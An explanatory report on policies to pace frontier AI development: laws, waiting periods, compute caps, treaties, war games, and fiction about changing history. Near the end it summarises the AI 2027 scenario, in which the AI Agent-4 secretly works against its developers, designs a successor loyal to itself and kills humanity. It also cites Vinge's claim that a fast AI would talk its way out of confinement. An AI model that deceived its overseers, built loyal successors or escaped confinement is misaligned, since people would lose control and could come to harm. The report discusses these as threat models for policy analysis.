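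The companies have since acted mainly on access for evaluators. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four outside groups. Safety researchers told NPR that the pilot fell far short of the employee-level access Altman had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, NPR, 2026). Mowshowitz agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but he praises the choice of evaluators and thinks the pilot may well satisfy the weaker White House accord.

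Evaluators are useful even without a limit on pace, because rivals will not trust a limit that nobody can check. But their work alone is like measuring CFCs in the air without agreeing to produce less. METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate covers the weeks after Amodei's essay. Anthropic might have moved even faster if he had not changed his mind, but there is no public sign of a slowdown. In November Amodei proposed legislation that would include speed limits, and described some voluntary actions by Anthropic as first steps towards following its principles. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

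### Laws already passed

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act applies from January 1, 2027, to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must also publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), describes it as the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

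The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. An amendment in July 2026 postponed separate duties for AI in high-risk uses, such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028.

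None of these laws limits how fast capabilities may grow or requires permission to begin a training run. European law comes closest, because it lets the European Commission order a company to restrict a dangerous model or withdraw it from the European market. The state laws rely mainly on disclosure backed by modest fines. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, about eight minutes of revenue for Anthropic at its September rate of $65 billion a year. Disclosure could still make later limits possible if companies also had to report how fast their internal research is moving and how much of it is automated. Mandatory waiting periods, treaties and licensing would go much further, but so far they have only been proposed.

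The US government has also intervened case by case, twice restricting or delaying access to frontier models in the five weeks to mid-July, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Such interventions can keep a dangerous model from the public, but the company may still be able to use it to develop the next one.

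## Modelled policies and war games

In his second essay on pacing, published November 30, 2026, Amodei proposes a set waiting period after a company trains a significantly more capable model, before the company could use it to improve later models. No government has tried such a rule, so the only estimates of what it would achieve come from simulations.

### Amodei's proposals and their modelled effect

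Amodei would set the waiting period at perhaps 60 to 90 days and let a government agency lengthen it. It is one of five principles he wants in US law, along with risk assessments for each new frontier model, outside testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, and a rule tying capability gains to safety improvements. The government could block a company's internal use of a model as well as its release. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with him on both points.

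Anthropic has adopted a weaker waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving capabilities. It has also delayed pretraining (the long initial stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project put these measures into the group's takeoff model in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). In the model, a wait of 60 to 90 days delays a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) by a median of about two months and the broader TED-AI milestone by about 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait throughout takeoff delays SAR by about two weeks and TED-AI by about four. The six-week delay to one pretraining run postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days,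 which Lifland considers slightly too low.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same model through to superintelligence (ASI). They also estimated that a 14-day wait would delay ASI by 37 days. In September Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two.

### Why a wait compounds and a single delayed run does not

The pace of research depends on the best model researchers are allowed to use, and a waiting period delays their access to better ones. If a company finishes a better model in March, a two-month wait means its researchers use the previous one until May. They work a little more slowly than they could have, so they finish the next model later. That model has to wait too, so the rule lengthens the generation time in every cycle of the feedback loop.

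The loss is small at first, because the older model is only slightly worse. As progress speeds up, the gap in ability between models two months apart widens, so the same wait causes a larger loss.

Suppose a company is progressing at twice its old pace, and its pace doubles again each time it makes as much progress as it once made in a year. Under the rule, its researchers use their current model for the first two months, then always use one that is two months old.

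| Further progress, in years at the old pace | Months needed without a wait | Months needed with a two-month wait | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 | 5.3 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 6.5 | 8.4 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 7.6 | 10.4 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 8.1 | 11.6 | 3.5 |

The delay ends up longer than the wait itself. Similarly, Lifland estimates a longer delay to TED-AI than to SAR, which comes before it.

Delaying one pretraining run does not change the loop. Anthropic's researchers can spend the six weeks running experiments, improving existing models and finding better methods for the delayed run, which should produce a better model than it would have in November. The company loses the use of a somewhat better model for about six weeks. If that model would have made research 6 percent faster, the loss is 6 percent of 42 days, or about two and a half days of research. Later runs do not have to wait, so the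 loss does not repeat.

### How far to trust the estimates

Lifland calls his assumptions generous. For the 60–90-day estimate, he assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, whereas Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. A company could comply with Amodei's version by advancing in steps too small to trigger it. Each figure is the median of a wide distribution. Gould and Bostock's results come from the same model, so they are not independent support.

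That model had also just failed to predict the acceleration at Anthropic. Its estimated delays may still be partly useful, because each delay is the difference between two simulations, and an error in the date of a SAR affects both. But the delays also depend on how much research speeds up as models improve, which the AI Futures Project seems to have misjudged.

Another model, in *AI Takeoff* (2026), shows how much a forecast can depend on a single assumption. It adapts the AI Futures Project's approach but distinguishes between two skills. One is judging whether a result from a small experiment will hold at a larger scale, which AI can practise because it can check the answer. The other is judging whether the result will be of real value, which is much harder to check. TED-AI arrives in June 2027 if AI improves at both skills equally fast, but in February 2029 if it improves at the second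 only a sixth as fast. This 20-month difference is at least four times the difference Lifland expects a 60–90-day wait to make.

All of this makes 14 days look short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the wait to slowing from 90 kilometres per hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of a takeoff from the dangerous stage. Six waits of 14 days total 84 days, and the real delay would be shorter because research continues during each wait. Lifland is more favourable, calling the commitment "non-negligible" and good practice for a longer wait.

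### Checking a waiting period

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026) proposes a way for developers to prove that they waited before deploying a particular model internally. A developer would file a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model's exact weights, with an auditor. For a fixed number of days afterwards, it could use that version only for safety testing. It could continue training the model during that time, because a ban on further training would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing.

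A hash reveals nothing about a model that the company never filed. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company can break almost any limit on research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. So even a rule about dates requires an account of what all the company's chips are doing.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that companies use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. The longer this wait, the more effective it would be, and the more tempting to evade. It would also postpone the point at which AI systems could sabotage research or shape the next model to share their goals.

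### Caps on computing power for research

Once auditors have accounted for a company's chips, a government can limit how the company uses them. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of computing power that goes into improving capabilities. In their example, a company cuts that share from 64 to 19 percent, raises the share that serves customers from 19 to 51 percent, and gives more to safety research and misuse detection. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year.

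A cap works quickly because it immediately reduces the number of experiments researchers can run. Lowering research's share of compute from 64 to 15 percent cuts research compute by a factor of more than four. In the AI Futures Model, total compute grows by about 180 percent a year, and at that rate research compute would take about 17 months to return to its old level. The delay is shorter than that because researchers keep making progress with the compute they still have.

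*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) argues that compute caps are as good as waiting periods before deployment, or slightly better. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period matters more once AI does most of the research. The post recommends ideally combining the two, and otherwise pushing for whichever is more feasible.

Under Larsen and Dean's proposal, companies would log every job on their chips, classify it, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the reports. Classification is the hard part, because much work improves both safety and capabilities. Larsen and Dean count all such work as capabilities research. A company could also get around the reporting by renting chips elsewhere or training its models on the answers it gives to customers.

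In the supplements to the proposal, Dean and Larsen concede that basic auditing would fail against a company determined to cheat. They think stronger measures could keep the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of a company's total computing power, a company that reported using 15 percent could be using 21 percent, two fifths more than the law allowed.

*How to pace the US frontier* proposes a way to avoid part of the classification problem. Companies would have to set aside perhaps 25 percent of their compute for transparent safety research and publish nearly all the code and results. They would have little reason to use that compute for capabilities research, since competitors could read the work.

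A cap can also fail when it ends. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* concludes that a limit on training compute leads to rapid progress afterwards if it ends suddenly or developers evade it, and if they can then largely catch up to where they would have been without it. A company that returned from 15 to 64 percent overnight would have more than four times as much research compute. Raising the cap gradually would reduce this risk.

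Some people who want to slow down prefer other methods. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, would rather block the internal use of new models than reallocate compute. The economist Li Gan questions whether the extra compute for safety has to come from capabilities research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes a model in which this compute can come from customers instead, which leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged.

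In Gan's model, moving compute from customers to safety researchers early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if it starts lower. The best rule he tested that also cut capabilities research lowered the probability by at most one more percentage point. But the starting probabilities are inputs to the model, and the result depends on how much safety researchers can learn from extra compute. If they mainly need time, or more capable models to study, the extra compute will help them less.

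### Safety conditions for each step

Amodei would rather tie the pace of development to evidence of safety. Once a model passed a certain level of capability, the government would block its training or use unless safety and security had improved to match. *How to pace the US frontier* describes a stricter version in which independent assessors estimate the danger from everything a company does. The law would cap that danger at a level such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month. To go further, a company would need a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe enough.

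This approach rewards safety directly. Companies could move faster when they had good evidence, or agree to use algorithms that were ten times less efficient but safer. The limit is less strict than it sounds, because a risk of 1 percent a month adds up to about 11 percent over a year and 30 percent over three.

More seriously, nobody knows how to measure such a risk. Honest assessors' estimates could differ tenfold, and a hostile government could use the uncertainty to punish one company or favour another. The AI Futures Project considers a well-run version of this system ideal, but not the right way to slow down now. It prefers compute limits because auditors can count chips. Lifland still agrees with Amodei that the government should be able to block dangerous models, because he thinks leaving the decision to the companies would be worse.

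### A verified US–China agreement

Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how much time safety requires. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. The AI Futures Project proposes such an agreement, called Plan A, in *AI 2040*.

Under Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and superintelligence does not arrive until 2040. All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the frontier, and they advance slowly together. The plan also includes "mutually assured compute destruction", which implies that each side could destroy the other's AI data centres if the agreement broke down.

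Much of the checking relies on companies' research being public, which lets rivals and governments see how capable each company's systems are becoming and what precautions it takes. But a government could keep its own research secret, so the agreement would also depend on finding hidden chips.

Openness is also likely to provoke the strongest objections, because American companies would give away their most valuable methods and Chinese developers would no longer have to steal or reconstruct them. Amodei supports safety talks with China but wants to keep the export controls, and he insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

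In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States can take more time than a lead of a few months suggests. It has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and compute increasingly replaces researchers as AI does more of the research. The United States could therefore slow down and still speed up later if it had to. Parrack acknowledges that this advantage could shrink if export controls failed, or if China pooled its chips and American companies could not pool theirs.

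Timing is another weakness. If nobody slows down substantially, the AI Futures Project now expects a SAR in 2027, two years before the agreement in its own plan. Larsen and Dean's cap is meant to provide some of the missing time, and they say governments should use the extra year to negotiate something more durable.

### A halt

The most restrictive detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has warned about superintelligence for two decades. It drafts a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of common estimates for GPT-4, and monitor runs above 10^22. People could keep using existing AI that the coalition considered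 safe.

Anyone who owned advanced chips equivalent to more than about 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to register them and put them where inspectors could monitor their use. The treaty would also forbid research that brought superintelligence closer or made the limits harder to verify, because better algorithms get more from the same number of operations and would weaken a fixed limit on training every year. But research is much harder to inspect than a data centre, and a few people with a good idea need little equipment. Scher and colleagues concede that technical advances could undermine the agreement and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

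Amodei opposes any pause because he thinks it would risk letting authoritarian states get ahead and would delay great benefits. He also thinks companies can build AI safely if they take enough care, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they couldn't. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, objects more narrowly that a country might halt and later have to resume from a worse position. He is more open to pacing, but complains that nobody has settled what it means in practice.

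The AI Futures Project replies that a pause could be temporary and conditional. It would have American companies stop AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious. The United States would then try hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without falling behind. Enforcement could be simple at first. *How to pace the US frontier* suggests requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers.

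*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a similar plan for a single company, which would stop capabilities research, move its staff to safety and products, and resume the research if nobody followed. Both plans partly address Amodei's objection about China, since a failed attempt would lose months rather than the whole race. But the American lead in public models is only about three months, so even a short attempt could use up much of it. Whoever ran the pause would also have to decide when it had failed, probably from ambiguous evidence.

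Others worry that a halt would never end. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks this unlikely, because people would not forget about a technology with such large benefits.

### Bills before Congress

Three major proposals to regulate frontier AI were before Congress in early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Only the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

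Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it was signed. Even if the president had signed it that week, they would have started in about June 2028, later than the AI Futures Project expects a SAR to arrive. Lifland assumes a waiting period that starts in January 2027, so the resulting estimates do not show what any of these bills would achieve.

### What happens in war games

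Takeoff models represent a policy as an adjustable setting, while war games have people play those who would have to adopt, obey or evade it.

Intelligence Rising is the longest-running AI race game with published lessons. Teams play governments and AI companies over several rounds, deciding what research to fund and which public or secret actions to take, while facilitators judge the results. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, draws on the facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. Races between teams were destabilising, and players often reached international agreements that proved hard to keep. Cybersecurity mattered greatly, because a lead is worth little if a rival can steal the model. Unexpected crises could also dramatically change a game's course.

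The AI Futures Project ran about 25 tabletop exercises while preparing *AI 2027*, and further exercises informed *AI 2040*. These games focus on the takeoff itself, and players act for governments, companies and sometimes the AI systems. They are a good way to test whether a plan still works when other people have different aims. But the same group designs the games, writes the scenarios and recommends the policies, so agreement among them is much weaker support than separate groups reaching the same result.

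In the "Day After" games on artificial general intelligence from RAND, an American policy research organisation, players act as senior US officials facing a crisis that has already started. In one scenario, they have to respond to a wave of cyberattacks before they know whether a foreign state or an AI system acting on its own is responsible. Such a game can expose missing plans and legal powers, but it cannot show how likely the crisis is, because the designers decided that it would happen.

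### Whether players choose as leaders would

Role-play has had some success as a forecasting method. In 2005, Kesten Green tested it on eight real conflicts, including a hostile takeover and a dispute between countries over water. He disguised the conflicts so that participants would not recognise them. Students who acted out the parts reached the real decision 62 percent of the time. Game-theory experts who read the same descriptions predicted it 32 percent of the time, barely better than the 28 percent expected from guessing.

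Those conflicts were much easier to reproduce than an AI takeoff. They had known parties, a short list of possible decisions and no unfamiliar technology. The organisers of a takeoff game have to decide how capable each new model is, whether its developers can control it and whether inspectors detect cheating, and those rulings can determine the result before any player makes a choice. Players also know that nobody will die, lose an election or go bankrupt because of their choices. Some may cooperate because they came to a workshop on AI safety, while others may take risks because they find cautious play boring.

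The number of games adds little certainty. If something never happened in 43 independent games, it could still happen in about 7 percent of such games in the long run. These games are not really independent, since they share rules and facilitators. The 7 percent would also apply only to that game with those kinds of players, not to real governments.

Real leaders do not always behave as players do in a war game, even when they have played in one. In September 1964, several of President Johnson's senior advisers took part in Sigma II-64, a war game about Vietnam in which bombing failed to make the North give up. The United States began sustained bombing of North Vietnam six months later.

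War games are better at finding weaknesses in a policy than at predicting whether anyone will adopt it. Before imposing a waiting period on AI companies, a government could ask experienced AI researchers to play a company determined to evade it. If the researchers got around the rule by releasing many slightly better models, or hid the forbidden research on a partner's chips, the government would have found a real weakness in the policy, even if the rest of the game was unrealistic.

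## How fiction and scenarios make turning points look editable

Players in a war game can replay a decision, which nobody can do with history. Science fiction writers have let their characters go back and change history for almost a century. Their stories make it easy to assume that a catastrophe has a single origin and that the right person could go back and remove it. Some recent scenarios about AI also depend on a single decision, and someone in the White House has read at least one of them.

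### Changing the past

Critics call a moment on which the whole future depends a Jonbar point. The name comes from Jack Williamson's *The Legion of Time*, which the magazine Astounding serialised in 1938. SF Encyclopedia's *Jonbar Point* outlines the plot, in which a small boy named John Barr picks up either a magnet or a pebble. The magnet inspires him to a life of science that eventually leads to Jonbar, a good civilisation. If he picks up the pebble, he lives in obscurity and an evil empire called Gyronchi arises instead. The two possible civilisations fight over that moment because only one of them can exist.

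A Jonbar point is an extreme kind of pivotal point, and a very convenient one, since everyone in the story knows where it is.

In Ray Bradbury's "A Sound of Thunder" (1952), a tiny change also alters history, but nobody can predict how. A company sends hunters back in time to shoot dinosaurs. To avoid other changes, its guides pick only animals that were about to die anyway and make the clients stay on a raised path. One frightened client steps off the path and crushes a butterfly. When the party gets home, English spelling is different and an authoritarian has won a presidential election that he had previously lost.

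The meteorologist Edward Lorenz found something similar in the early 1960s, when rounding the numbers in a weather simulation eventually produced completely different weather. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. An error of one part in a thousand takes 20 days to become as large as the thing being forecast, and measuring ten times more precisely adds less than a week. If history works this way, almost any action, however small, can greatly change the distant future, but steerability stays close to zero because nobody can choose how it changes.

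In Isaac Asimov's *The End of Eternity* (1955), an organisation called Eternity knows enough to edit history. Its experts, known as Computers, calculate the smallest change that will give the result they want, and Technicians travel through time to make it. One Technician jams the clutch of a vehicle so that a young man misses a lecture. The man never takes up solar engineering, an invention arrives years late, and a war in the next century doesn't happen.

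Each change also rewrites the lives of people who never hear about it, and some people never exist as a result. The larger harm takes much longer to appear. As Eternity removes dangers one at a time, it also keeps eliminating space travel. When people finally reach the stars, other species have already settled there, and humanity loses heart and dies out. The Computers may have been right about every war they prevented, but they never counted the combined harm of their changes. People make a similar argument about AI when they warn that too much caution would forfeit great benefits.

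In Asimov's *Foundation* stories, which began in 1942, characters use forecasting to steer history. The mathematician Hari Seldon can predict how very large populations will behave, though not individuals. He foresees that the Galactic Empire will fall and that 30,000 years of barbarism will follow, but he calculates that a colony of scientists at the edge of the galaxy could shorten this to 1,000. He hides the details from the colonists, because people who knew the forecast would act differently and make it wrong.

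Secrecy protects the forecast, but it also means the colonists can't judge or correct the plan they are following. The plan breaks down when a mutant called the Mule, who can control other people's emotions, conquers the colony. Seldon's statistics could not account for one exceptional person, and a hidden group of psychologists has to restore the plan.

The heroes of *Terminator 2* (1991) try to prevent a nuclear war by stopping the creation of Skynet, the military AI that will start it. They persuade the engineer whose work leads to Skynet to help them blow up his laboratory. This makes sense in the film because nobody can repeat his work without a chip that only he has, which came from a robot Skynet sent back in an earlier attempt to change the past. Real AI has no such single source, because people at many companies in several countries know how to build it. Even in the films, the 2003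 sequel reveals that the heroes only postponed the war.

In *Hard to Be a God* (1964), by Arkady and Boris Strugatsky, historians from a peaceful, advanced Earth live in disguise on a planet that resembles medieval Europe, with orders not to interfere by force. One of them, living as the nobleman Don Rumata, watches a new regime murder doctors, poets and anyone else who can read. He asks a local doctor, Budakh, what a god ought to do for such people. Budakh suggests giving everyone plenty of food, and Rumata answers that the strong would take it from the weak. Rumata raises similar objections to each new suggestion. In the end Budakh asks the god either to remake people entirely or to let them go their own way.

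Rumata can't bring himself to do either. After soldiers kill the woman he loves, he fights his way through the city with his swords, but this improves nothing. The Strugatskys make it hard to justify speeding up a society's development, even for people who believe they know where its history leads. Anyone steering an AI takeoff would know less than Rumata and would have to live in the society they had changed.

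### What would make a turning point editable

Stories about fixing history mostly assume that people know which moment matters, that someone who wants to change it can, and that the consequences of the change stay contained. Real decisions about AI have cast doubt on each of these assumptions.

People often fail to recognise a turning point as it happens. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free research preview, using technology much like what it already sold to developers, and staff later said they had expected little from it. It became one of the fastest-growing consumer products ever, and rivals hurried to respond. A time traveller who wanted to prevent the current race might well go back to that release, but hardly anyone at OpenAI that day would have known why. The assumption that people will recognise the moment works better for decisions they schedule in advance, such as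 a vote on a bill or the publication of a model's weights, though even then they may not know how much depends on the decision.

The power to change something can also be an illusion. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. The board had clear legal authority to do so, because the company had put a non-profit in charge so that it could overrule commercial interests. Within days, nearly all of the roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman was back in less than a week, and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. A diagram of who controlled OpenAI would have put the board in charge and left out the power of the staff and the main investor to undo its decisions.

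The effects of an intervention also spread beyond its target. Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 partly because they worried that Google would dominate advanced AI. OpenAI's success then pushed Google to move faster. In 2021 several senior OpenAI researchers left to found Anthropic, partly over concerns about safety, and Anthropic now competes at the frontier too. Two attempts to make AI safer therefore added two strong competitors to the race. They may still have been worthwhile, since Google might have built the same systems alone and with less public scrutiny, but nobody can check what would have happened without them.

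That last difficulty doesn't arise in the stories, because Asimov's Technicians remember the history they replaced and can compare it with the new one. Someone who delays an AI system never sees what it would have done, so if nothing terrible happens, both supporters and critics of the delay can claim they were right.

### Futures with little to edit

Some of the best-known writing about a takeoff leaves people much less to change. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge, a mathematician who also wrote science fiction, thought that writers like him had felt the change early. When they tried to extrapolate technology carefully, they kept reaching a point in the near future beyond which they could imagine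 nothing.

"If the technological Singularity can happen, it will," Vinge wrote. He argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic or military advantage that a country which bans it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He also had little faith in safeguards. He thought a mind running a million times faster than its keepers would eventually talk its way out of confinement, and that an AI with strict built-in rules would be less capable than one without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous kind.

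Vinge still thought people were free to choose the starting conditions for the singularity, which he compared to an avalanche that something small can trigger. But he warned that the right nudge may be unclear, which puts him closer to Bradbury than to Williamson. He had hoped that improving human intelligence with computers would be safer than building separate AI systems, but after examining the possibilities he concluded only that it might provide more options.

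The inventor Ray Kurzweil leaves even less room for intervention. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he plots how much computing a fixed sum of money could buy over the twentieth century, through five kinds of hardware, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits. On a logarithmic scale, the line climbs steadily through the Depression and two world wars, and no inventor, company or government has a visible effect on it. Kurzweil extends such trends to predict human-level AI by 2029 and a singularity in 2045.

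But a change can be too small to see on such a chart and still matter a great deal. Suppose computing per dollar doubles every 18 months, and the chart covers an increase of 10 million billion times. A two-year delay lowers the line by a factor of about 2.5, which is only 2.5 percent of the chart's height. Dario Amodei hopes to gain about that much extra time for safety research. The curve also shows only the price of computing, so it would look the same whether one company or a hundred controlled the resulting AI.

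### Two votes in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the fate of the world depends on a committee vote. By autumn 2027, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, relies on an AI system called Agent-4 for much of its research. Safety staff find signs that Agent-4 is working against them, and a whistleblower leaks their memo to the New York Times. The White House responds by setting up a committee of company and government representatives to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The evidence against it is circumstantial, and a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

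AI 2027, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, has two endings. An oversight committee votes 6–4 to slow down AI development in one and 6–4 to continue in the other, so the outcome depends on how two members vote.

If the committee continues, Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, and officials come to depend on the successor's advice. Kokotajlo and colleagues put the point of no return around the end of December 2027, during a holiday season of fast growth and unusually friendly politics. The AI later kills everyone with a biological weapon. If the committee slows down, OpenBrain switches to systems that are easier to monitor and eventually builds a superintelligence that obeys the committee, so even in this more hopeful ending a handful of people control the future. In the AI Futures Project's summary, the committee "thankfully" exercises that control mostly for humanity's benefit.

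The AI Futures Project wrote the race ending first, asking at each stage what seemed most plausible, then went back to the vote and wrote a more hopeful continuation. It did not choose this fork by looking for the most sensitive moment in a takeoff, and an earlier one might have mattered just as much. Without the leak, for example, there would have been no committee to vote. The project says in a note that the second ending was harder to write because it had to reach a good outcome from a difficult position. It tried many other branches and invites readers to write their own from wherever they think the story goes wrong.

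A vote this close would also be hard to forecast. Seldon's method needs enormous populations so that individual quirks cancel out, which they don't in a group of ten. If each member independently has a 60 percent chance of voting to continue, at least six of them will do so only 63 percent of the time. Among 10,000 such voters, a majority to continue would be practically certain. When only a few people decide, each person's choice can change the outcome, which may make it both easy to change and hard to predict.

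The fork also depends on OpenBrain's lead. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) instead gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors, each only a month behind. In that scenario, a vote to slow down one company would probably settle much less. And if people lose control through gradual disempowerment, there may be no meeting at which anyone could have prevented it.

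### Choosing a plan in *AI 2040*

*AI 2040* gives the decision to a government instead of a committee, and invites the reader to choose among five plans. Plan A is the verified deal between the United States and China. Plans B, C, D and S cover the other main ways the United States could respond to superintelligence, including not responding.

The form makes it unusually important to know which parts are forecasts. The AI Futures Project describes the adoption of Plan A as a recommendation and what happens afterward as a prediction, so the scenario is a forecast conditional on an unlikely event. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the two governments had not acted. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who summarise a long interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's writers give Plan A or something like it a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts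 the risk of total catastrophe at about 15 percent even if it does. Together, these figures imply a 4 to 17 percent chance that the plan happens and avoids total catastrophe.

A list of possible plans can make a turning point look easier to change than it is. The interview discusses a "decision point" for an American president in 2028 or 2029, but a president would need support from Congress, the companies and Beijing. In a comment on the announcement by the AI Futures Project, a reader named Csaba Tóth objected that the scenario leaves its political assumptions unstated. It seems to assume that by 2028 the country's leaders will see AI mainly as a race to superintelligence with China, though many politicians now treat AI and China as separate issues. He also thought it neglected the obvious possibility that the government would take over the AI companies.

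### Testing a policy by writing its story

The AI Futures Project writes policy as a story to apply a method it calls scenario scrutiny. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* asks anyone who proposes a policy to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. At every step, the writer has to ask what happens next and whether everyone is acting in line with their own interests. If nobody can write such a story for a policy, the policy probably has a flaw.

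Many people say that the United States should beat China to AGI. To write a scenario in which it does, they would have to decide what the country would do with its lead. If it had a year before China caught up, it could spend that time sabotaging Chinese projects, negotiating, or just enjoying faster growth. A scenario can also show where a proposal might fail. Retraining workers whose jobs AI takes over, for example, won't help much if AI can soon do the new jobs as well.

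The method also changed the group's own plan. The group wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before either had built a superhuman coder. While writing the story, they realised that a robust agreement would need ways of checking compliance, many of which did not exist. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop them, and it became a higher priority in their real recommendations.

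One plausible story doesn't show that a policy is good. The group compares such a story to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid, which lets a client reject bad proposals but doesn't oblige anyone to accept the rest. The group also admits that a detailed scenario can make its writer too confident and hide which details matter.

Psychologists have measured that overconfidence. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the same suspension would occur. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together.

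The more detailed forecast can't be more likely, because every future with an invasion and a suspension is also a future with a suspension. But the invasion made the suspension easier to imagine, so the combination seemed more than three times as likely. This error is called the conjunction fallacy.

A more charitable reading is possible because different people answered the two questions. Some in the first group may not have thought of Poland. If so, the scenario drew attention to a real danger, and 0.14 percent was too low. A vivid scenario can alert people to a danger they overlooked, but it can't make the whole sequence more likely than its ending. Someone who finds *AI 2027* convincing should consider a loss of control by any route more likely than one that involves a leaked memo and a vote in October.

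The experiments are a more serious problem for scenarios in which a plan works. Tversky and Kahneman warn that scenarios favour a plan's success, which takes a series of likely steps, over its failure, which can happen in many unlikely ways. Suppose an agreement to slow AI could fail in 20 independent ways, each with a 5 percent chance. Each failure would seem contrived in a story, but the chance that at least one would occur is about 64 percent.

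This objection doesn't apply to scenario scrutiny if people use it only to find flaws. Tversky and Kahneman themselves accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible. The AI Futures Project gives a low probability for Plan A separately from the story, so it isn't relying on vivid detail to make the plan seem likely. Readers could still overestimate the plan's chances if they remember the story and forget the number.

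Using several scenarios helps because planners who work from just one are more likely to anchor on an initial estimate (Brookings, 2020). *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), combines six major uncertainties into five futures. It leaves out any action by the UK government so that officials can test the same policy in all of them. A policy that helps in four of the five futures is a safer choice than one that works very well in a future written to suit it.

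### From the screen to the White House

Fiction has occasionally influenced policy. The best-documented case is *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager unwittingly breaks into a military computer by telephone and the computer nearly starts a nuclear war. President Reagan watched it at Camp David on June 4, 1983, the day after it opened. The following Wednesday, at a meeting about nuclear arms talks, he described the plot and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like that could really happen. A week later Vessey told him that "the problem is much worse than you think" (Kaplan, 2016, *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*).

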